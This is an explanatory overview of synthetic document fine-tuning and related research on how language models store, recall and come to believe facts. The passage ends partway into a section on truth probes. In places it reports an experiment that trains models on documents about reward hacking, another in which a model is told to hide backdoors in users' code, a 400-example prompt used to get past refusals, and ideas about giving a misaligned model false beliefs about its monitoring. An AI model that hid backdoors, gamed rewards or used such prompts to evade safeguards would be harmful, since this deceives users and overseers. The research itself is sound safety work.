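# Synthetic document fine-tuning: how language models learn facts from documents, and how chat training affects whether they believe them

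## What synthetic document fine-tuning is, and what counts as belief

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) is a method for changing what a language model treats as true. Researchers choose a claim, have a language model write thousands of articles, papers and posts in which the claim is true, and then train the model they want to change on those documents, much as it was first trained on web pages and books. The claim can be true or false, but most experiments use false ones because a model that starts repeating a false claim almost certainly learned it from the new documents. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) describe a version of the method that later studies build on. Most of them worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

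### How a model is trained

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers train it in stages. In pre-training, by far the largest stage for most models, it learns to predict the next token across a vast collection of web pages, books and code, and it gains most of its factual knowledge there. A model fresh from pre-training continues whatever text it gets, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Some developers then add a stage called mid-training, in which the model goes on predicting documents from a smaller and more deliberately chosen set. Post-training turns the model into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations, then on comparisons between better and worse answers, and often by reinforcement learning, in which the model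 tries out responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

SDF can be applied at more than one stage of training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used synthetic documents in the middle stage, before the training that shapes the assistant's values. Wang and colleagues mostly applied SDF to finished assistants such as Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta. Researchers then don't have to repeat post-training, but training on documents after chats can damage what the model learned from the chats.

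### Which tokens the model learns from

Training on documents and supervised training on chats use the same objective, the next-token loss:

L(θ) = −(1/M) · Σₜ mₜ · log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p_θ is the probability that the model, with weights θ, assigns to that token given the ones before it. The mask mₜ is 1 if the token counts toward L and 0 if it does not, and M is the number of tokens that count. Training adjusts θ to reduce L. A counted token with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the sum, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so unexpected tokens add the most.

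If each word is one token, all five words of the document "Orders cluster near Fibonacci levels" count toward the training loss. The model has to predict "cluster" after "Orders", "near" after "Orders cluster", and so on. In a chat with the same content, the user asks "Where do orders cluster?" and the assistant answers "Near Fibonacci levels". Ordinary chat training gives the user's four words a mask of 0 and the assistant's three a mask of 1. The model's predictions for the answer still depend on the question, but the model isn't trained to predict what users write.

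This choice affects how well a model takes up a fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) replaced the training documents with generated chats in which the assistant kept asserting a false claim. The model took up the claim less well when they masked the user's messages, as is usual. When they trained on both sides of the conversation, the chats worked as well as documents. This suggests, but does not establish, that ordinary chat training is weaker here more because of the mask than because of the conversational format.

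Many SDF experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves most of the model unchanged. LoRA freezes each large weight matrix W that it adapts and learns a small correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so the model computes with W + BA (up to a scaling factor). The rank, which is the inner dimension that B and A share, limits the changes the correction can make. Wang and colleagues used a rank of 64 for the open models.

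### From one claim to 40,000 documents

Slocum and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier Anthropic study, used a close copy of that study's pipeline to implant 24 false facts. One was that human traders unconsciously favour prices that match Fibonacci ratios, an effect called Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring that a Dr Elena Marconi supposedly discovered in 2018. The effect and Marconi are both invented, although real traders do sometimes watch Fibonacci levels such as 38.2% and 61.8%.

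The pipeline starts from a **universe context**, several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true. For the trading claim, the trained model's answers show that this world includes brain scans by a Dr James Chen at Stanford, an analysis of 14 million retail trades, and a Swiss hedge fund, Aurelius Capital, whose predictions improved by 23% once it modelled the effect. The claim alone would leave too much open. For example, another of the 24 facts is that gravity follows an inverse cube law, which leaves open whether a year on Earth would still have the same length. The context can settle such questions once, before thousands of documents answer them differently.

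A language model first lists the **key facts** in the universe context. For the trading claim, these would include Marconi's discovery and the clustering of retail orders. For each key fact, the model then brainstorms **document types** that might mention it online, such as a finance textbook, a news report or a trading forum. It comes up with **document ideas** for each type. A news report, for example, might be an interview with a fund manager who changed her order system after reading Marconi. The model writes several **documents** from each idea, with the whole universe context in its prompt so that details such as who found what and when are consistent across documents.

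In the next step, **revision**, a model criticises each draft and rewrites it. This removes placeholders left where names should be, and sentences that state the truth instead of the invented claim, such as a remark that nobody has ever shown any unconscious pull towards Fibonacci levels. Wang and colleagues first credited revision with a large gain. In June 2025 they reported that, because of a bug, the model writing the first drafts had not received the universe context, so revision had been repairing unusually bad drafts. Once they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly.

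Researchers then train the model on the documents, usually 40,000 of them and usually for a single pass. At about 500 tokens each, the documents total 20 million tokens, which Slocum and colleagues could generate for about $80 per fact with Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also put a fixed marker, the document tag, in front of every synthetic document, left it out of the loss, and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without these steps, the model brought up the implanted fact in conversations that had little to do with it, a problem of salience. With the tag, the model learns to associate bringing up the fact with a marker that users never type, but it still learns the fact itself.

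OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted only chats, so Wang and colleagues had to format each document as a chat, with a tag as the user's message and the whole document as the assistant's reply. The models learned the claims more strongly this way, but lost more of their general ability.

Slocum and colleagues tested whether branching into document types and ideas matters by holding the number of documents fixed and varying how many distinct prompts had produced them. In the least varied case, the documents were plain paraphrases of the universe context. Variety made little difference when they asked the model about the fact directly, so repetition is apparently enough for a model to recite a claim. But variety helped a lot when a question required the model to reason from the fact to something else.

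### Why researchers want it

One use of synthetic document fine-tuning is to build models with a known flaw, to test methods for finding flaws. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discuss, but never demonstrate, Claude's tendency to earn a high score without doing the task as intended. They found that such documents could make a model do this more often or less often, though they call the results preliminary. The flaws in models built this way can be too easy to find. Slocum and colleagues found that asking a model whether it held any surprising beliefs often brought out the implanted fact, probably because the synthetic documents use words that express surprise far more often than normal web text.

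Researchers can also use SDF to give a model a chosen belief and test how it then behaves. Wang and colleagues used SDF to teach a model that human reviewers skip any code below a comment telling them to ignore it, then instructed the model to hide backdoors in the code it wrote for users. The model sometimes added such comments, which would lead an investigator to the backdoor. The result is modest because stating the claim in the model's instructions also worked. Researchers hope SDF would be more useful for a model that distrusts its instructions. A related idea is to give a misaligned model false beliefs about how its developers monitor it.

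Synthetic document fine-tuning can be used to make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge, by training the model on a false version of it. Wang and colleagues did this for four topics, including ricin and Molotov cocktails, then used a prompt containing 400 examples of compliance to get past the model's refusals. The model almost always gave the false version. For example, its recipe for a Molotov cocktail listed orange juice, baking soda and mint. The trained models' score on a standard test of refusing harmful requests fell slightly, from 0.96 to 0.90. It is still unknown whether a determined user could recover the true recipe by cross-checking answers.

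In the fourth use, which involves no deception, Li and colleagues teach a model its own guidelines through documents that discuss them. They report that two models with identical later training can adopt different values depending on which guidelines the documents described.

Training a model to believe false claims also raises an ethical concern. Current models often express discomfort at the idea of being taught falsehoods, and a model that expects this may come to distrust true statements from its developers. Wang and colleagues recommend that anyone who deploys a model changed in this way tell the model so, even if they don't name the facts.

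### Belief as behaviour

None of these uses works if the model merely parrots the documents, so the studies need some account of belief. Wang and colleagues define believing a fact as "behaving consistently with that fact in a wide range of contexts", and add that it is uncertain whether language models have beliefs in any deeper sense. They measure it with four kinds of question. Two are multiple choice: one asks for details of the implanted fact, and the other makes the model pick between the true and the false version. A third is an open question about the fact, which another model grades. The fourth is the hardest to pass. It shows the model full descriptions of both worlds and asks it to reason about which is more likely to be real. (Slocum and colleagues call this test Context Comparison, and the earlier study calls it Generative Distinguish.)

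The four measures do not always agree. After training on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity, Claude 3.5 Haiku applied that law when it solved a physics problem, but identified the inverse square law as true when it saw descriptions of both. In the backdoor experiment, the model also scored near zero on the comparison test for the claim about reviewers, but still acted on the claim when it wrote code.

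Results like these support an objection to describing models as having beliefs at all. A person who believes that a bridge is unsafe will normally say so, avoid it and warn others, and we credit them with one belief that explains all three. A language model may instead have only a collection of belief-like tendencies, each tied to some kind of prompt. If so, the question of what it "really" believes has no answer. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, come close to this view in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Detecting deception requires knowing what a model takes to be true, and they argue that claims about a model's beliefs are difficult to establish at best and possibly underdetermined. One of their examples is role-play, where a model may be asserting something or just following the script, and its words can be the same in both cases.

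Slocum and colleagues tested a version of that case. They told an ordinary model to pretend that a false fact was true, and it scored well both on open questions and on choosing between true and false, so high scores on those two tests cannot distinguish belief from pretence. The pretending model did badly when the instructions also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. Models trained through SDF mostly kept affirming the claim under similar pressure, except where it contradicted basic knowledge of the world. Because of this difference, Slocum and colleagues speak of belief depth, which covers how widely a model applies the fact, how well the fact survives challenge, and whether the model represents it internally like other things it takes to be true. A weaker form of the objection still applies, because more pressure tests can narrow down what kind of tendency a model has, but none of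 them shows that a single state is behind all its answers. The behavioural definition is still usable as long as each claim of belief comes with the test that supports it.

### Recall, open conversation and tasks

The tests fall into roughly three groups, and the trading claim supplies an example for each.

**Factual recall** is how often a model states the implanted fact when asked about it directly. For example, a model might be asked why retail traders' orders cluster around certain price levels, and it passes if it names Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring. Most of the questions in the first Anthropic study measure factual recall, including many it labels "Open-Ended Belief". Those questions allow free-form answers but still point to the fact.

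**Open-ended behaviour** is what the model says or advises when the fact is relevant but nobody has asked about it. Slocum and colleagues had a user on a committee redesigning a master's degree in finance ask whether students should take more psychology and neuroscience or stay with quantitative methods. The question mentions neither Fibonacci nor Marconi. The SDF-trained model recommended the psychology courses and cited Marconi's research and Chen's brain scans in support. The recommendation alone would prove little, since plenty of people would give it, but the invented evidence shows that the model was using the claim it was trained on.

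An **agentic evaluation** gives the model a task to pursue over several steps, usually with tools. For the trading claim, the task was to improve an underperforming trading algorithm using market data, a research database, a toolkit for modelling traders' behaviour and a program for testing strategies on past prices. In one of the printed responses that use the claim, the model plans to look up Marconi's work and writes code that builds the anchoring effect into the algorithm. But that response is a single long plan, and the code never runs. A model that ran the test on past prices might find that the effect added nothing, and Wang and colleagues warn that an agent in regular contact with outside information could gradually correct an implanted belief.

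The groups are also scored differently. In the tool tasks, Slocum and colleagues told the grading model to mark doubtful responses as ambiguous, and left those out of the percentage. For advice like that given to the finance committee, they usually told the grader to count silence about a surprising false claim as belief in the truth. A response that ignores the claim can therefore be excluded from the first score but lower the second, so equal percentages on the two tests need not mean equal use of the fact.

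## How facts in documents are stored and recalled: learning a small library of books

Factual recall is the least demanding of these tests, but a model can fail it even after training on documents that state the fact explicitly. This problem is easiest to study with true facts that are new to the model, because nothing it has already learned contradicts them. In *Synthetic Continued Pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2025) tried to teach a small open model, Llama 3 8B, the contents of 265 little-known articles and short books. The model then had to answer questions about them closed-book, without the texts in its prompt.

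Synthetic continued pretraining trains a model in the same way as SDF, but the source texts are real and the generated documents should stay faithful to them.

The texts, many of them science fiction or journalism, come from a reading comprehension test called QuALITY. They average about 5,000 tokens and total 1.3 million. Yang and colleagues used the test's 4,609 four-choice questions and added the title and author to each, so that questions such as "what does the author think about...?" made sense on their own. Llama 3 8B scored 39.5% before any further training; guessing would give 25%. GPT-4, a much larger model from OpenAI, scored 51.3% from memory and 86.1% with the text in its prompt, so it could read well enough to answer most of the questions but didn't know many of the facts.

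Yang and colleagues trained the model on the 265 texts themselves, choosing the best number of passes and the best share of ordinary web text to mix in. It scored 38.2%, slightly worse than without this training. They suggest that heavy training on a narrow set of texts may damage the model's general command of English, and that each fact may appear in too few forms for the model to learn it properly. Their experiment doesn't separate these two explanations, but earlier work had tested the second directly.

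### Stored but out of reach

A model trained on the web that correctly answers where Abraham Lincoln was born may have learned this from a biography or from the same question paired with its answer. To distinguish these cases, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and trained small models from scratch on their biographies. Each biography had six sentences, each giving one fact. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at MIT, and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. They then fine-tuned each model on questions about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half, who had appeared in its training data only through their biographies.

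With one biography per person, the models could recite the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Birth dates accounted for much of that score, because the birth date always came straight after the name. A larger model and 1,350 passes over the data didn't solve the problem. With five biographies per person, each worded differently and with its sentences in a different order, accuracy rose to 96.6%. Rewording the sentences without reordering them gave 41%, while shuffling the same six sentences five times gave 70%, so varying the order seems to help at least as much as varying the wording.

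To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each fact from the model's internal activations at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned to predict Meta Platforms from all the text before it, including the birth date, town and university. A question such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" contains the person's name but none of the other details the model relied on. After training on varied biographies, the classifiers could predict nearly all six facts as soon as the model had processed the name.

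A model has stored a fact if it can reproduce the sentence that states it, but it can extract the fact only if it can also state it in response to a different prompt, such as a question.

Allen-Zhu and Li also found two ways around the problem that leave a person's single biography unchanged. Varying the biographies of only some people raised accuracy on the rest. Mixing questions about half of the people into the training from the start gave 86.6% accuracy on the other half. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) traces the benefit of such mixed training to parameters used for both storing and recalling facts. These parameters are concentrated in a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another, and disabling those heads cut recall by 90%. A large model trained on the web has already read about many subjects in many wordings,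 so a developer who adds one more fact to it will probably get better recall than the near-total failure of these small models suggests.

That may be why variety mattered so little for direct questions in the experiment by Slocum and colleagues. They started with a model that could already answer questions, and they never trained it on copies of a single text.

### A fact asked the other way round

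Rewording does not help with every question. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues showed that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", which they called the reversal curse. The training texts in *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) are a good example. They describe an invented film, *Difficult Pair*, with two real actors. One text reads "A new movie stars Tom Cruise and Josh Hartnett", and four others reword the fact but also put Cruise first.

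After training on these five texts, a model can correctly complete "Tom Cruise starred in a movie with", but it will generally fail on "Josh Hartnett starred in a movie with", even though starring together is a symmetric relation.

The reason is the next-token loss. For the sentence above, the loss includes a term for predicting "Josh Hartnett" after "A new movie stars Tom Cruise and". It also includes one for predicting "Tom Cruise" after "A new movie stars", but the model sees only the earlier words when it makes that prediction. No term trains the model to predict Cruise from Hartnett. Even a thousand more paraphrases with Cruise first would not add one, but the single sentence "A new movie stars Josh Hartnett and Tom Cruise" would.

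The effect was still reliable enough in 2025 for Nief and colleagues to use it as a tool, at least in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues mention it as a possible reason why the model learned so little from the raw books. A book on dentistry, for example, may always present the link from fluoride to enamel and never the reverse. Their remedy changes the text but not the training objective.

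### From 1.3 million tokens to 455 million

Their method, EntiGraph, has two steps. First, a language model reads a source text and lists its entities: people, places, objects and concepts. For "Defining Decay Down", a magazine article by David Plotz about dentists, the list includes checkups, fluoride and enamel. Second, the model gets the article again with two or three of these entities and writes an analysis of how they relate. One analysis discusses how fluoride and enamel interact and how this relates to the article's main point.

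The number of possible prompts grows quickly with the number of entities. An article with 30 entities has 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, and each one gives GPT-4 a different angle on the same material. Repeated requests to "rephrase this article" have no such source of variety. Using these entity prompts, GPT-4 wrote 455 million tokens, 350 times the length of the originals. Yang and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B on this text for two passes, with some ordinary web text mixed in.

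Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. When Yang and colleagues trained on smaller samples of the synthetic text, accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling added about the same number of points. Training on simple paraphrases of the books also helped, but accuracy rose more slowly. They tested paraphrases only up to 38 million tokens, so the accuracy at 455 million can only be extrapolated.

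GPT-4 might have added knowledge that wasn't in the books. To check this, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a much weaker model, write 334 million tokens instead. Accuracy was lower at every dataset size but grew at the same rate, which suggests that the gain comes mainly from the books. The researchers also checked 150 sentences of the GPT-4 text by hand. About half were subjective, and the rest were almost always true to the source.

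Training on synthetic documents achieved about 80% of the gain from searching the books. The untrained model scored 60.4% when it could search the texts and read the best matches, and the trained model scored 62.6% with the same search access.

The model also kept this knowledge after a further round of chat training. When asked how dentistry in the United States has changed, with no mention of Plotz, the resulting assistant listed the rise of cosmetic dentistry, a theme of his article. This is only one example, and a model that had never seen the article might well say the same. Yang and colleagues found stronger evidence when they asked for longer summaries of the texts from memory. This assistant covered more of the main claims with few extra errors, while an assistant trained on the raw books mostly added false claims.

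### A model of the growth

Yang and colleagues use a simplified mathematical model to explain how a language model can learn more from text that adds no new information. Suppose there are V entities, and the source texts directly state the relation from x to y with probability p = λ/V, so that each entity has about λ outgoing links. In a table M, the entry M(x, y) is 1 if the language model has learned the relation from x to y, and 0 if not. Training is pure memorisation, so if the books link A to B and B to C, a model trained on them learns those two relations but not the one from A to C.

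Each round of synthetic writing picks a random pair (x, y) and looks for the shortest chain of stated links from x to y. If there is one, the new text spells out the relation from x to every entity along the chain, including y, and the model memorises these too. If there is none, nothing happens. After t rounds, the share of all pairs that the model knows is approximately

Acc(t) ≈ p + C · (1 − Σₖ μ(k) · (1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

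Here C is the share of pairs that some chain connects. These pairs fall into classes k by how soon they come up in the writing, with a fraction μ(k) in class k. Each round has a chance aₖ of teaching any given pair in class k, so the pair is still unknown after t rounds with probability (1 − aₖ)ᵗ. Some pairs come up early because they lie along many chains, while others come up only when the random draw picks that exact pair.

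Accuracy therefore grows in three phases. At first it rises in proportion to the amount of text. Once the model has learned the easy pairs, each further gain needs several times as much text, which gives the logarithmic growth seen in the experiment. Finally accuracy levels off at about p + C, because rewriting cannot connect entities that the sources leave unconnected. C equals (1 − ρ)², where ρ is the smallest solution of ρ = exp(λ(ρ − 1)). With two links per entity, ρ is about 0.20 and C about 0.63, so more than a third of the pairs cannot be connected.

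The curve fits the measured accuracies closely, but a sum of exponentials can fit many smooth rising curves, so this is weak evidence for the mechanism. The experiment also stopped before any plateau appeared. The model still shows how rewriting can help without adding information, because the rewritten text states relations that were only implicit in the sources. The model's weakest assumption is that language models never work out such relations on their own.

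### Letting the model choose how to study

EntiGraph applies the same method to every text, whereas *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2026) has the model generate study strategies suited to each document. The model then applies each strategy separately to produce a new training text. For the Wikipedia page on the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, the strategies included making a timeline of the winners, putting their names into a rhyme, and linking each winner to something familiar, such as John Hopfield to the Hopfield network.

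Lin and colleagues at Meta tested this on SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts. They kept only the 3,449 questions whose references included a Wikipedia page. They trained Llama 3.1 8B either on those pages or on roughly four billion words that one of the methods generated from them. They did the same with FinanceBench, which asks about companies' financial filings. In one version of Active Reading, the prompt also described the kind of test to come, such as a trivia competition.

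| Training text | SimpleQA subset | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 10.5% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 17.6% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading, test not described | 63.3% | 26.8% |
| Active Reading, test described | 66.3% | 25.2% |
| No further training, source in the prompt | 65.9% | 44.4% |

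On SimpleQA, the trained model did as well from memory as the untrained model did with the right page in its prompt. Telling the model about the test made little difference to the improvement. On FinanceBench, where many questions require calculation or reasoning, putting the document in the prompt still worked much better than relying on memory.

Active Reading may work better because its texts are more varied. Texts it produced from the same page shared fewer word sequences with one another than paraphrases or question lists did. This fits the biography experiments, although a comparison of four methods can't rule out other differences. The methods differed less in how many of the answers they stated. Lin and colleagues checked 100 questions and found that all the methods covered most of the answers fairly quickly, and that the generated questions and answers, not Active Reading, covered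 the most. Using a more capable model to write the texts did not help, since the 8B model scored 62.3% after training on text from a 70B model, against 66.3% with text it had written itself.

It is still unclear whether Active Reading beats EntiGraph. Lin and colleagues left EntiGraph out of their comparison because Yang and colleagues, on their own test, had found that it did worse than generated questions and answers.

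The 66% also depends on the model studying only the relevant pages, about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When Lin and colleagues added up to 16 times as many pages, accuracy fell substantially. In later runs that mixed in still more of Wikipedia, the weaker models gave plausible wrong answers. One named Geoffrey Hinton as the 2010 Rosenblatt winner, though he won in a different year. A higher learning rate combined with much more ordinary pre-training text brought accuracy back, but Lin and colleagues say they don't fully understand why.

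With these changes they trained an 8B model on a trillion tokens generated from all of Wikipedia. It scored 23.5% on the full SimpleQA, up from 7.3% and above the 17.1% of Llama 3.1 405B, a model 50 times its size. Its scores fell by about 6 points in school mathematics and 9 in basic programming. In his dissertation, *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), Yang still calls learning from small collections after pre-training "highly data-inefficient", and the use of a trillion tokens for one encyclopedia supports that description.

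### Where a new fact sits

These experiments show which texts make a fact retrievable, but not what changes inside the model. When a model has learned that Brad Pitt appears in a new film with another actor, the co-star's name might become available as soon as the model reads "Brad Pitt", or the model might retrieve it only at the last word before the answer. Nief and colleagues call the first route enrichment and the second recall. Their paper *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (ICLR 2026) introduces a method of the same name to tell them apart.

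A transformer, the kind of network behind all these models, keeps a running vector for each token. Each layer adds to that vector, first through attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then through a feed-forward network, which transforms the result. Researchers often look for facts by replacing the vector at some point with one from another run of the model, but this also deletes everything that earlier layers had added, which makes it hard to tell whether a layer retrieved the fact or only passed it along. Grafting leaves the vector in place and swaps the weights that act on it.

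The method needs two copies of a model, one from before fine-tuning on the new facts and one from after. Take the prompt "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". The researcher decides in advance which tokens get the new weights, for example only "Brad Pitt". The program processes the prompt one token at a time, loading the new weights for the chosen tokens and the old weights for all the others. At each token it saves the vectors that attention will read later, so whatever the new weights extracted at "Brad Pitt" remains available when the old weights process "with". At the end, the researcher checks whether the co-star's name is among the five most likely next tokens. For component c at token t, the weights are

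θ̃_c(t) = θ_c^new if γ_c(t) = 1, and θ_c^old if γ_c(t) = 0

where the switch γ can select whole tokens or single parts of the network.

Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on just under 10,000 short texts about 1,000 invented films with real actors. They then used the new weights only at the first actor's name and the last token, with the original weights elsewhere. All four models were nearly as accurate as with the new weights throughout. When they did the reverse, accuracy was close to zero. So the new facts enter the computation at the name, at the last token, or at both. In Google's Gemma, using the new weights at the last token alone gave 53% accuracy, against 100% for the fully fine-tuned model. In GPT-2 XL, an older model from OpenAI, using them at the name alone gave 28%.

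These percentages overstate how often the model would answer correctly, because they count a success whenever the right answer is among its top five guesses. In one example with Gemma, the correct first name, Elizabeth, counted as a success because it ranked fourth, with a probability of 4%. The model would normally have answered Julie, which had a probability of 50%. Nief and colleagues report that each route looks weaker on its own when fewer than five guesses count.

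Even so, this result qualifies the finding from the biography experiments, where Allen-Zhu and Li tied extraction to whether the model had the fact available by the time it had read the name. Gemma could often produce the answer when the old weights processed the name and the new weights processed the last token. The training texts may partly explain this, since half of the templates were meant as questions with answers, much like mixed training.

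Nief and colleagues used the reversal curse to find which parts of the network retrieve facts. They trained one model on co-stars named in a single order and another on both orders, so only the second could answer reversed questions. They then copied parts of the second model into the first, at the last token only. In Gemma and Llama 3, most of the ability transferred with the late feed-forward networks and the matrix that writes attention's output into the running vector. When they left out that matrix, accuracy fell by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama 3.

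These results all concern one-step facts in short, repetitive sentences. In a blog post, *Localizing finetuned information in transformers*, Nief reports a test on more natural text, with Gemma trained on 20 Wikipedia articles about recent films and five rewrites of each. The name and the last token together again recovered nearly everything, but each was weaker alone.

The researchers also trained models on real films with shuffled casts, so that, for example, Keanu Reeves starred in *The Departed* alongside Meryl Streep. They were surprised to find much the same pattern as for invented films. A model seems to retrieve a false fact by the same routes as a new one, even when it had already learned the true fact. But the test measures only whether the model produces the name, and a model that names Streep might still reject the claim when asked whether it is true.

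## Implanting the claim that cakes bake at 450°F: how deep the belief goes

Most cake recipes call for an oven at about 350°F (177°C). Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, one of which is that professional bakers use 450°F (232°C) and add frozen butter, vinegar and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract to the batter. A model trained on documents that make these claims might answer 450°F when asked directly but still rely on 350°F everywhere else. The researchers therefore tested whether the model uses the false fact when nobody has mentioned it, whether it abandons the fact under pressure, and whether its internal activations for the fact resemble those for true statements.

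### The facts and the rival methods

They sorted the facts into four classes by how hard each should be for a model to accept. Two of the classes depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends.

| Class | Number of facts | What the claim contradicts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Basic knowledge of the world | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Technical knowledge, on closer inspection | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
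| Before the cutoff | 5 | Reports of a recent event in the training data | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights in August 2022 |
| After the cutoff | 5 | Nothing in the training data | The Assad regime crushed the uprising of December 2024 |

The cake claim counts as egregious. The researchers assigned these classes by judgement, but they also tried to measure plausibility directly. Before training, they recorded the probability that the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions about each fact. This probability explained almost 60% of the variation between facts on most of the later tests. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted the results less well.

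For most experiments, the researchers implanted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, training it on the usual 40,000 documents and 40,000 web pages. They compared this method with two others. The simpler one is prompting, which states the false fact in the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before a conversation. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts for each fact, making each as convincing as it could, and the researchers kept the one that worked best on the Context Comparison test.

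The other method, AlphaEdit, changes the model's weights directly. It treats a matrix W in one of the feed-forward layers as a lookup table. When the model reads "The optimal temperature for cake baking is", the phrase about cake baking produces a vector k, and Wk helps determine what comes next. AlphaEdit looks for a correction Δ that maps k to a new vector v, one that leads the model to continue with 450°F, while leaving other knowledge alone:

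(W + Δ)k ≈ v, with ΔK₀ ≈ 0

Here K₀ holds vectors that the researchers collected from 20,000 passages of Wikipedia. The method suits facts that link one thing to another, such as a country and its capital. A universe context is a whole story, so they had to split it into single sentences and make each one an edit. Short sentences lost their context. For example, "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment. In long sentences, k also carried information about the surrounding words, so the edit attached to that wording. The edited models often picked up one piece of the story but did badly on almost every test, and adding more rewordings of each sentence didn't help.

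### Bakery budgets and smart ovens

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model uses the claim without being asked about it by giving it tasks such as writing the code for a smart oven. They also asked about consequences of the claim, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery needs for hot equipment. The most indirect questions were Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations built from several guesses. They asked the model to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long the ovens last and therefore on how hot they run.

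SDF and prompting both did well. The models used the implanted facts in most of the tasks, though less reliably when the facts were egregious. They also used them in reasoning several steps away from the original claim. For example, false beliefs about gravity affected a model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The facts also carried over to Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the training documents were in English.

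For the Fermi questions, the grading model checked for specific details of the false story, not for a changed answer. One question about the trading claim asked how much tuition graduate programmes in behavioural psychology and quantitative finance bring in each year in the northeastern United States. The SDF-trained model cited Fibonacci Behavioral Anchoring as a reason for the programmes' growth and estimated $66 million. The prompted model also cited the effect but estimated $23 million, while the AlphaEdit model never mentioned it and estimated $23.4 million. The score therefore shows that a fact entered the model's reasoning, but not that the conclusion depended on it, so a model could score well just by bringing up its implanted fact too readily.

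Prompting also did about as well as SDF on these tests, and a prompted model may simply be following its instructions.

### Under pressure

The two methods began to give different results once the researchers challenged the models. In one test, they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". Models trained with SDF on claims outside the egregious class barely changed their answers, but the prompted models often went back to the true answer.

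In Kansas, 59% of voters rejected the "Value Them Both" amendment, but the synthetic documents called it "Value the Unborn" and said it passed by 52% to 48%. When told to doubt its training, the SDF-trained model still reported the invented result, while the prompted model gave the real one.

The researchers also had each model answer a question in line with the false fact, then told it that a different model with some false beliefs had written the answer, and asked what was wrong with it. Trained models mostly missed the error. The SDF-trained Kansas model, for example, quibbled about the status of a six-week abortion ban and confirmed that the amendment had passed. Models did better with the least plausible facts. The model trained on inverse cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when criticising a text, much like Claude 3.5 Haiku in the earlier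 study. Models found somewhat fewer errors when told that the text was their own.

In the debate test, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the implanted fact over four turns. SDF-trained models mostly held their position and often tried to persuade their opponent with details from the documents. The Kansas model, for instance, attributed the narrow win to high turnout in rural counties. The prompted model eventually admitted that its story was "problematic". But the opponent's case in the Kansas debate was weak. The opponent mostly argued that such a close vote couldn't have had such immediate legal effects, even though a four-point margin is enough to pass an amendment.

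A better test of pretence uses questions where a wrong answer would cause harm. Models like Llama have been trained to avoid causing harm, so a model that is only pretending should be more likely to stop. An ordinary model told to pretend gave the false answer much less often on these questions than the SDF-trained models did, at least for the subtle facts and those from before the cutoff.

Reasoning for longer did not consistently weaken the implanted beliefs. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that can think in text before it answers, and told it to look critically for contradictions. They tried asking it for up to 30 steps of thought, telling it to think as if it had a full working day, and forcing it to use a set number of tokens. In one case, Qwen's reasoning mentioned that 350°F is common advice, and the model still settled on 450°F. It switched positions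 partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The test stopped at 1,200 tokens because Qwen only repeated itself after that, so a model that makes better use of long reasoning could give different results. The researchers suggest that current training may give models little reason to question facts they already accept.

Outside evidence had a much larger effect. When a simulated web search returned the full true story, the SDF-trained models often gave up the implanted fact. But ordinary models were about as easily swayed by a search result that supported the false story. The models seem to defer to search results in general, so we can't infer much from this about how firmly they held the fact. Losing the implanted fact would still be a practical problem for anyone who deployed such a model with web access.

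Across several families of open models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, belief in the implanted facts stayed level or rose with model size. To test whether prior knowledge of SDF would make a model less likely to adopt the implanted facts, the researchers first trained it on 40,000 paraphrases of the Anthropic blog post that describes the method, and then on the usual documents. The facts took hold just as well.

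### A standard probe and an adversarial one

A **truth probe** is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether a statement is true. If h is the vector of activations at the statement's last token, the probe computes

P(true) = σ(w · h + b)

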